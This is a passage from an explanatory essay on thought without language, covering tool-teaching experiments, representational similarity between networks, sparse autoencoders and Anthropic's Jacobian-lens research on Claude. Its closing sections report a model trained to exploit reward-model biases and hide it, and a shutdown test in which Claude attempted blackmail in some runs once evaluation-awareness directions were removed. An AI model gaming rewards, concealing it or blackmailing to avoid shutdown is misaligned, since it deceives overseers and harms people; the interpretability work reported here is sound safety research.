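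The rays experiment shows that analogies help people solve problems, but not that different analogies make people understand the same thing differently. Gentner and Gentner tested this second claim with the two analogies for electricity described earlier, water in pipes and a crowd passing through gates. They first looked for students who already thought of electricity in one of these ways, and asked them what happens when someone adds a second battery or a second resistor to a simple circuit. Those who thought of flowing water did better with batteries, and those who thought of a crowd did better with resistors. We would expect this from the analogies, but each group had fewer than ten students, and the students were not randomly assigned their analogies, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

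Gentner and Gentner therefore taught the analogies to other students. The crowd analogy again helped students with resistors connected side by side. Contrary to their expectations, the water analogy did not help with batteries, apparently because many students did not know how the pressure from two reservoirs would combine. The experiments support the claim that people reason with analogies instead of just using them as figures of speech. They don't show that the students needed an analogy to learn about circuits, because Gentner and Gentner did not compare these lessons with an equally good lesson without an analogy.

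### Teaching with and without speech

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues had 184 students learn to make simple stone tools to find out what speech adds to teaching (*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, 2015). The students tried to strike sharp flakes off a lump of flint, called a core, with another stone. An expert taught the first student, who then taught the second, and so on, in chains of up to ten people. Each student had five minutes to learn. The researchers varied what tutors were allowed to do.

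| What the tutor could do | Usable flakes made by the first pupil | Chance that one strike made a usable flake |
|---|---|---|
| Show the pupil finished flakes only | 16 | 3% |
| Make flakes while the pupil watched | 18 | 4% |
| Also slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 20 | 6% |
| Also use gestures | 22 | 7% |
| Also talk | 25 | 10% |

Each strike was more than three times as likely to succeed when learners could talk as when they saw only finished flakes, according to estimates from a statistical model. Watching an expert helped very little, probably because the strikes are fast and it is hard to see exactly where they land.

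By the fifth person in a chain, the advantage had disappeared, and pupils who could talk with their tutor did about as well as everyone else. As the chain went on, people also said less to their pupils and got more of it wrong. They soon stopped passing on correct advice about the angle at the edge of the core, though they remembered for longer that they had to strike near the edge. Morgan and colleagues think a label such as "platform angle" helps people pick out what matters and teach it to others. They also think the benefits would have lasted longer if pupils had been able to practise between lessons.

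Two later experiments disagree about how much speech adds to gesture. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) taught some of their 71 participants with speech but no gestures, which Morgan's team had not tried. On average, 15 per cent of the flakes were usable with no instruction, 19 per cent with speech alone, 27 per cent with gestures alone and 30 per cent with both. Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction, and adding speech to gestures made no significant difference.

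Cataldo and colleagues say that Morgan's results don't show a significant advantage for speech over gesture on any single measure. Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence for an advantage across all six measures taken together. Both can be true, because six small differences in the same direction can together be strong evidence even if none is significant alone.

Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, tested whether 30 beginners could learn a method in which they turned the stone core over after each strike and used the scar left by the last flake as the surface for the next strike. Ten watched an expert, ten also received instruction through gestures, and ten also received spoken instruction. Everyone worked alongside the expert first and then alone. The researchers pieced the flakes back together to see which ones the beginners had made with the method.

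| Instruction | Flakes made with the method beside the expert | Flakes made with the method alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

People taught only with gestures did the physical work nearly as well as those taught with speech, but they almost stopped using the method when the expert left. They had probably been copying one move at a time, while many of those taught with speech had learned the rule behind the moves. This may explain why the other experiments disagree. Gestures can show someone where to hit a stone, so counting only good flakes may not measure what speech adds.

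None of these experiments directly tests explanation. The learners had to know how to make a flake, but nobody tested whether they knew why a flake comes off at one angle and not another. A student can follow the rule "turn it over every time" without understanding why it works.

G.S., the man who found 39 of 40 number rules, shows that people can pass on some rules without spoken or written sentences. He used symbols on paper to explain to the researchers that one rule reversed the numbers in a list. His explanation still depended on shared symbols, because he and the researchers both knew how to read digits and lists.

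### Experiments that could settle more

The evidence is strongest for the claim that adults can think without producing or understanding sentences. It is weaker on whether they could have learned to think that way without language, and almost nobody has tested whether people can explain causes to each other without it.

To find out whether learning depends on language or just on symbols, researchers could repeat the experiment with the two boxes. Some children would hear a new word for each position, some would see a coloured token for it, and the rest would get neither. If tokens helped as much as words, the benefit would come from having a symbol for a relation, as it may have for the chimpanzees. Researchers could run a similar test for exact numbers by teaching adults who have no number words to keep a tally with pebbles. If those adults could then match a hidden row of eight spools,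 they would not need number words to remember exact amounts.

An experiment on explanation would need a device whose workings people can't see, such as a box with two switches and a lamp. The lamp lights only when the left switch is down and the right one is up, because the right switch cuts off the current when it is down. One group of teachers would explain the box in speech, another with drawings, and a third only by demonstrating and gesturing. In each group, only half the teachers would be allowed to compare the box to something familiar, such as a tap and a blocked pipe. The pupils would then see a box with one wire moved and point to what they expected to happen. Finally, each pupil would teach somebody else.

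Pupils who had only memorised which switches to press would do well with the first box and badly with the altered one. If pupils of silent teachers predicted what the altered box would do as well as pupils who heard an explanation, and the pupils they taught in turn did too, that would show that people can explain at least simple causes without language. If the silent teachers' pupils could only copy what they had seen, while the others could predict what would happen, that would be the best evidence so far that explaining needs language. Comparing lessons with and without the tap analogy would show whether an analogy is necessary or just saves time.

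## Whether neural networks form the same concepts as people

The more concepts people and a machine already share, the less people would have to learn to follow its explanations. Researchers look for shared concepts by comparing which things each system treats as alike. Comparing activations number by number would not work, because two networks may use lists of different lengths, and nobody can read a person's concepts off as a list.

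### Measuring similarity

Suppose two networks process the same four pictures. Network A describes each picture with two numbers and network B with one.

| Picture | Numbers in A | Nearest picture in A | Number in B | Nearest picture in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | Wolf | 10 | Wolf |
| Wolf | (0, 1) | Dog | 12 | Dog |
| Lizard | (3, 0) | Dog | 31 | Fern |
| Fern | (7, 0) | Lizard | 30 | Lizard |

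The numbers have nothing in common, but three of the four pictures have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the similarity score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Unrelated networks would score about 0.33, because each picture has three possible neighbours. With larger collections, researchers often take each item's ten nearest neighbours in each system and score the similarity as the average share that the two systems have in common.

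Some measures also account for distance. In network A, the fern is four times as far from the lizard as the dog is from the wolf, whereas in network B it is only half as far. The lizard is the fern's nearest neighbour in both networks, but its relative distance differs.

People can take part in these comparisons by picking the odd one out. Given the dog, the lizard and the fern, most people would presumably pick the fern, because the other two are animals. Network A also picks the fern, because its representations of the dog and the lizard are the closest pair, but Network B picks the dog.

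A high score does not rule out concepts that only one system has. If the bank's direction 4,017 affects only a few applicants, ignoring it might hardly change which applicants are near one another.

### How far networks resemble one another

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared image models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours (the items it represented as most similar to each other) tended to match those of the image models. But at most about 16% of neighbours matched, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

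Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks are unrelated, because longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by chance. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, but stayed at about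 0.85 on a measure that compares nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on which things are close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this is too narrow. They joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two models shared. In the example above, network A links dog to wolf, dog to lizard and lizard to fern, while network B links dog to wolf, lizard to fern and wolf to fern, so they share two links out of three. This overlap, which covers the whole collection and not just close neighbours, also grew with the models' capacity. The trend weakened when the researchers required the lengths of the links to match too. Networks therefore seem to converge on which things are related, and much less on how similar they are.

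A more serious challenge is that the score depends on the number of pictures. In a collection of about a thousand, a dog's nearest neighbour may be a wolf only because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the image model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption naming the same make of car. Scores for pairs of image models and pairs of language models fell much less. The score for images and text stayed steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items.

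Koepke and colleagues conclude that image models and language models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because a short caption rarely mentions which way a car is facing. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The result is good evidence against the idea that all networks are approaching a single representation. It is less discouraging for explanation, since most ordinary words name broad categories.

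### Translating without a dictionary

If two models organise texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which of their activations correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for whole passages. They took a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another, and trained a translator to meet three requirements:

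1. A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from the other model's real embeddings.
2. Translating an embedding into the other model's numbers and back should return the original.
3. Passages that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

The task is like matching two maps of the same country that have no place names and are oriented differently. The pattern of towns is enough to line them up.

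The researchers tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. The real embedding closest to the translation belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. The translator was less reliable with material unlike its training data. On medical records, success ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, success ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

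Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tried the harder task of matching pictures with text, again without any examples of captioned pictures. On average, the right match came 15 per cent of the way down the list, which would be about 1,500th out of 10,000. Guessing would put it 5,000th, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, would put it about 6th. The alignment could still sort pictures into ten categories with 47 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This fits Koepke's finding that pictures and text share broad categories and little else.

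Similar methods work across human languages. Schnaus and colleagues recount that researchers had already aligned the word embeddings of different languages without translated pairs. Huh and colleagues describe work by Moschella and colleagues, who connected an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French. An encoder turns a text into numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into an output. The method describes each text by how similar it is to a set of reference texts, instead of using the raw numbers. The descriptions match if the reference texts match and the two networks organise texts in similar ways.

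These results show that networks trained on different languages learn much of the same structure. This may be because the people who wrote their training text are alike. English and French speakers have similar bodies, live in similar places, and have been translating one another's books for centuries.

### Where networks differ from people

Adversarial examples are the best-known sign that networks and people process pictures differently. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. For example, a network might label a picture as a cat when everyone still recognises it as a dog.

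Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions two possible explanations. The network may have failed to represent what is in the picture, or it may be using a pattern that helps it predict the answer. Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that supports the second explanation. They found that networks rely partly on predictive textures that people don't use. If a faint texture usually goes with cats, a network can learn to look for it, and adding the texture to a picture of a dog may then change the network's answer. On this account, networks use some concepts that people lack, even to recognize familiar animals.

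Adversarial examples also show why a network can label ordinary pictures as people do without that being strong evidence that it shares their concepts. Räz points out that where people see a plane, a network may see a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both concepts would fit the same photographs at an airport, and they would give different answers only for something like a ribbed steel pipe. Similarly, a network can learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and it will be right until it is shown a husky on snow.

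These are individual failures. To look for systematic differences, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) gave people and image models the odd-one-out task in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They compared each model's choices with the choice most people made, which random guessing would match a third of the time.

| What the three pictures showed | Agreement among people | Models before extra training | Models after extra training |
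|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Things from the same category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

(Models can score higher than people in this table because the majority's choice is easier to predict than any one person's.)

Before the extra training, the models were often good at telling categories apart but poor at capturing what different categories have in common. One model put lizards close to some plants and fruit because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, much as network B does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model trained on text as well as images, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better, so learning from text had not removed the difference.

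To reduce it, the researchers first adjusted one large image model until it predicted people's choices well. They then used it to generate a very large number of artificial judgements and trained the other models on them. After this training, the models placed lizards closer to other animals. They also improved at some tasks unrelated to imitating people. They got better at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs that are easy for people but hard for networks.

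This result gives some support to both sides. Ordinary training had not led the models to group things as people do, which counts against the idea that good learners arrive at human groupings by themselves. But if those groupings help a network deal with unfamiliar pictures, they probably reflect something real about the world, and a better learner might find them without help.

### Sparse autoencoders

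All these comparisons use whole activations. To find out whether a network has a particular concept, researchers have to divide its activations into parts, and the sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for this. It is a small network that researchers train on a larger network's activations. For each activation, it works out a strength for every feature on a long list, often many thousands, and sets most of the strengths to zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. In a common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

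(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total strength of all the features)

The number λ controls how strongly training favours descriptions that use few features. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They might name a feature "bridge" if it is strong in passages about bridges.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this method does not find a network's basic concepts, meaning a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Some researchers had hoped it would. Small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and the features in larger ones can often be divided. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions found by the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

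The length of the list can affect which concepts it includes. Suppose a network's pictures come in ten colours and ten shapes. With a list of 20 features, one for each colour and one for each shape, describing a red square takes two features. A list of 100 can have a separate feature for every combination, so describing a red square takes only one. Since training favours using few features, a longer list may replace "red" with "red square", "red circle" and eight others.

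Even autoencoders trained on the same data can produce different lists, according to the 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The network itself could still have stable concepts, and Leask and colleagues think the tool can still be useful if researchers choose a size that suits their purpose. But researchers can't determine how many concepts a network shares with people by counting the familiar names on such a list, because a different list would give a different count.

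### Why networks might resemble people

Where networks' concepts resemble people's, this may be because the world has natural divisions, as the convergence view holds, or because the networks copied people's divisions. Language models learn from what people have written. Image models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, and often from labels that people chose.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, Huh and colleagues report that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. They obtained a similar arrangement by recording which colours occur close together in photographs. The match could come from a reality that text and photographs both record, but it could also come from human vision, because people write about colours as they see them and manufacturers design cameras to suit human eyes. *The Representational Alignment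 Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds share a structure but rejects the conclusion that they are converging on an underlying reality.

Networks can also become more alike when they learn from data other than human text. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, studied models trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The models whose representations revealed more about the recordings were more alike, but larger models were not consistently more alike. This similarity between models doesn't show that any of their concepts are like ours.

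A network that has never learned from text would be a better test. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. It learned to judge whether a picture belonged to a category, and it represented each category with its own set of 20 numbers. The similarities between its categories correlated only modestly with those in two models of human concepts, at 0.14 and 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even this resemblance may be partly due to people having chosen the categories.

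Researchers could remove more of the human influence by training networks on recordings that nobody had selected or labelled, such as video from cameras fixed to wild animals. If those networks sorted new pictures as people do, the similarity would be hard to explain as copying. Researchers could also rewrite a language model's training data so that it always treated mushrooms as animals but otherwise described them accurately. If the model still grouped mushrooms with plants, that would suggest it relied on the other facts about them, whereas grouping them with dogs would suggest it had adopted the text's classification.

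Similarity scores alone cannot show what a concept is about, whatever the training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the evidence for convergence and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks. To test the network that relies on snow, researchers could remove the snow from the wolf pictures and see whether its answers change. They could also alter its activations directly, as researchers did with the network that learned Othello.

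Tests of this kind would be most informative on a task where networks start out worse than people and end up better, such as Go. They could show whether any resemblance to expert players lasts once the networks overtake them. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that it would.

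## How much of a language model's reasoning uses concepts it can put into words

A model could share many concepts with people and still reason using different ones. To find out which concepts it uses, researchers have to identify concepts in its activations, change them, and see whether its answers change. A team at Anthropic did this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for concepts the model could name, then tested how much of its reasoning depended on them.

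### The Jacobian lens

Completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" seems to require working out that the animal is a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" isn't in the sentence or the answer, so if the model uses the concept, it must be somewhere in the activations.

The team looked for it by measuring how activations affect what the model may later output. Slightly raising one number in an activation changes the numbers in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later positions. For very small changes, doubling the change doubles the effect, so the relationship can be described by a table of rates called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one final-layer number per unit of change in one earlier number.

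The rates vary from text to text, and a single text shows only what the model does with a concept in that text. The team therefore averaged the tables over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is the activation at a given layer and position, h′ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one, and ∂h′/∂h is the table of rates. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, the team computed

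scores = W × norm(J × h)

The product J × h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer. The function "norm" rescales the result, and W is the fixed table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary. This procedure, which the team calls the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of word-pieces, many of which are whole English words. In effect, each word has a direction in each layer, and it ranks high when the activation points strongly in that direction. For the sentence about webs, "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers.

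The lens also picked up calculations that the model never wrote down. The team told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When Claude was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order.

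An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the model's final step directly to an earlier layer. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model arranges information differently. *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the research, compares the two methods on a small open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The advantage isn't always large. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the open model Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens detected unspoken answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

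A model's vocabulary contains more word-pieces than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough word directions could reproduce almost any activation. To avoid counting every activation as words, the team allowed only sums of a few directions, usually 25 at most, each with a positive strength. The J-space is the set of activations that such sums can produce. Every activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

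### Changing a spider into an ant

"Spider" could be present in the activations without the model using it to get to eight. To test whether the model used it, the team measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged.

Suppose activations have only three numbers. The direction for "spider" is (1, 2, 2), the direction for "ant" is (2, 1, −2), and everything else lies along (2, −2, 1). An activation with 4 units of "spider", 1 of "ant" and 3 of everything else is

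4 × (1, 2, 2) + 1 × (2, 1, −2) + 3 × (2, −2, 1) = (12, 3, 9)

The swap turns it into

1 × (1, 2, 2) + 4 × (2, 1, −2) + 3 × (2, −2, 1) = (15, 0, −3)

When the team made this kind of swap inside the model, Claude's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

Other swaps changed a planned rhyme and an answer in Chinese. Claude followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with one ending in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another test, the team asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese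 word for "long".

On 50 two-step questions, the swaps changed the answer to the one that fitted the new concept in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain a little of the "8" direction, so that the swap changes the answer directly, without a second step. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". But the team found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

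A single swap can also change several inferences. With "China" in place of "France", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Brandom's parrot could draw no such inferences from "That's red". But across 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may do simple arithmetic without using the number words, or it may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't detect.

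### A small part with a large effect

These experiments show that word directions matter, but the rest of the activation might matter just as much. To compare them, the team made a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request such as "Tell me about France" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder.

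The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Variance here depends on squared length, so a part a quarter as long as the whole vector accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. *J-Space* points out that a 6 per cent share of the variance is not the same as a 6 per cent share of the information.

The team then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice for another item at every position in the text, using either the J-space part of the vector or the other part. They had scaled the two parts to the same size so that the J-space part was not at a disadvantage. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, using vectors for the unspoken middle step. The J-space part held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in those vectors.

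| What the team swapped | New item became one of the five likeliest answers | New answer to a two-step question became the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row explains much of the effect in the row above it. Changing the remainder sometimes caused later layers to put the new concept into the J-space, which then changed the answer. When the team prevented this by holding the relevant word directions at their original values, most of the effect disappeared.

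Pranav Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, split concept vectors in the same way for the open model Llama-70B and inserted each part into the model's activations. The model answered that it did not notice the parts outside the J-space, but Viswanath reports that they still had causal effects. The Anthropic result therefore concerns only which part of a concept the model can report and use in multi-step reasoning, since the rest can still influence the model.

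### What the model can do without words

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. The team gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

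A test with line lengths shows the difference between the two kinds of processing even more clearly. Claude can continue a text so that each line breaks at about the same width as the lines before it, which requires tracking how many characters a line has. While Claude was doing this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When the team swapped the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65 instead, but the same swap didn't change where it broke its lines.

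Polanyi's cyclists also follow a numerical rule without stating it, but most of them couldn't state it if asked. Claude could give the line length if asked, so a model may be able to put into words information that it uses without words.

To see how much Claude depends on the J-space in general, the team removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was likely to say next, since removing those would have damaged its answers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, pick the odd one out, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at completing analogies, translating, summarising, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets, and its accuracy on a set of two-step questions fell almost to zero.

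In tests of factual recall, removing the J-space barely affected answers to multiple-choice questions but damaged answers to trivia questions that offered no options. The team suggests that the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the task requires, but not when it can use a well-practised routine. They say they can't predict which tasks will need it.

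The removal hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems less when it wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, than when it had to answer at once. Presumably Claude could reread its intermediate results and had less need to hold them in its activations. People use written arithmetic in much the same way. Similarly, people in the Pirahã experiments had trouble with exact amounts once the spools were out of sight.

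Analogy completion and odd-one-out judgements both involve comparing things, but only analogy completion needed the J-space. This fits Gentner's distinction between noticing that things are alike and carrying a relation from one case to another. It also suggests that odd-one-out tests, which researchers use to compare networks' concepts with people's, may reveal little about the concepts a model uses in multi-step reasoning.

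### How many ideas fit at once

In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance. Several of these words can belong to the same idea. After Claude had read the single word "shark", for example, the lens also gave "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine".

The team therefore gave Claude long lists and checked which items were in the J-space after each one. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of them across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were in the J-space once Claude had read the first few, including those it had not read yet. Claude was apparently representing the category, and the lens output included the category's members.

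Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Anthropic invited the commentary because Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, helped develop global workspace theory, which the paper's title refers to. According to the theory, most processing in the brain happens in specialised systems that work separately. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where every system can use it, and people can then talk about it and reason with it.

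Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research because it gives them a version of their theory with a mechanism that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that something like a workspace developed through training without anyone designing it. They note that the human workspace relies on signals that loop back to keep a thought going, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each word-piece. They also think entry into the human workspace is all-or-nothing. After they raised this, the Anthropic team fed Claude blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations settled on one country or the other.

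The two neuroscientists also proposed a test of deliberate control. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Claude apparently needed the concept in the J-space to rule it out.

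Most public argument about the paper has been over consciousness. The Anthropic team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and how the model uses its concepts doesn't depend on the answer.

### Whether the lens finds only what it looks for

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that the researchers made global workspace theory trivial by reducing it to reportability. The mathematics does start from reportability, since the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. An effect of those directions on Claude's reports would therefore be unsurprising, which makes the figures of 59 and 5 per cent weaker evidence than they look.

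The evidence from the two-step questions is harder to dismiss. The formula doesn't require Claude to count legs using the same direction that makes it more likely to say "spider", or require such a direction to matter for naming an author but not for writing Spanish. Hoel's objection therefore seems right about the definition of a workspace but wrong about the main result.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness in AI systems, make a more limited criticism in the invited commentary. They accept that some of the model's representations are privileged, but doubt that these form a single workspace. One mechanism might make concepts available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, and the lens would pick up both because both affect later words. Word directions might also look unusually influential because the lens selects directions by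 their influence.

The averaging is another source of bias. If a direction made "spider" more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half, the two effects would cancel, even if the direction mattered a great deal in each text. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens is biased toward what they call coherent features, roughly, directions with strong and consistent effects on later activations. In small models where they could adjust this coherence, the lens responded as they predicted. The lens could therefore miss an important concept that a model uses differently in every context.

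Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the findings with colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda's commentary reports mixed results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
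| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-step result doesn't rule out a shortcut that the timing test made unlikely for Claude. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city". If so, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could reach "Paris" by adding a general association with France to "capital city", without first working out the country. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy to require two steps, and that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may come from a weaker model or from mistakes in the replication. Nanda is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a rough view of it. That seems fair, but the strongest evidence still comes from Anthropic's own models.

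Some practical evidence also suggests that word directions are useful for reasoning. *J-CoT* (2026) describes a method of latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in several steps through its activations without writing the steps down. A version that passed information between steps through the J-space averaged 53.9 per cent across four tests of mathematics, programming and logic, compared with 50.9 per cent for a version that used a format learned from scratch. The difference is small, but one would expect the J-space version to do better if models already use word directions for this purpose.

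### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens can name a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single piece for it. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that the two belong together. Other concepts may be spread over many words or not show up at all. The bank's direction 4,017, which matches no human concept, would be hard to recognise in a list of words.

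Nanda's team found an example of how much a model's vocabulary matters. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single pieces, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens found this phrase and a few similar ones when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, such as puns, crossword clues and the first lines of poems. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these phrases, Qwen became less likely to recognise that a sentence was a pun. The finding is preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have the same concept and that the lens can't find it because no single English piece expresses it.

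The lens also gives a list of words rather than a sentence, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three fit together. For the same reason, the lens can't settle cases like Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans", although the model may well represent how the words are related in a way that the lens doesn't reveal.

An auditor can still use a list to decide where to look. The Anthropic team studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-space even when someone asked the model an unrelated question, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version of the model without that training, and the logit lens did not show them.

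Evidence about what such words do is less certain. In one safety test, Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could have used for blackmail. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the team removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Nanda points out that removing the directions may have changed Claude's behaviour only by stopping it from writing these words in its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the directions affect what Claude does, but does not establish that they act as unspoken thoughts.

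### What this means for the dispute about language

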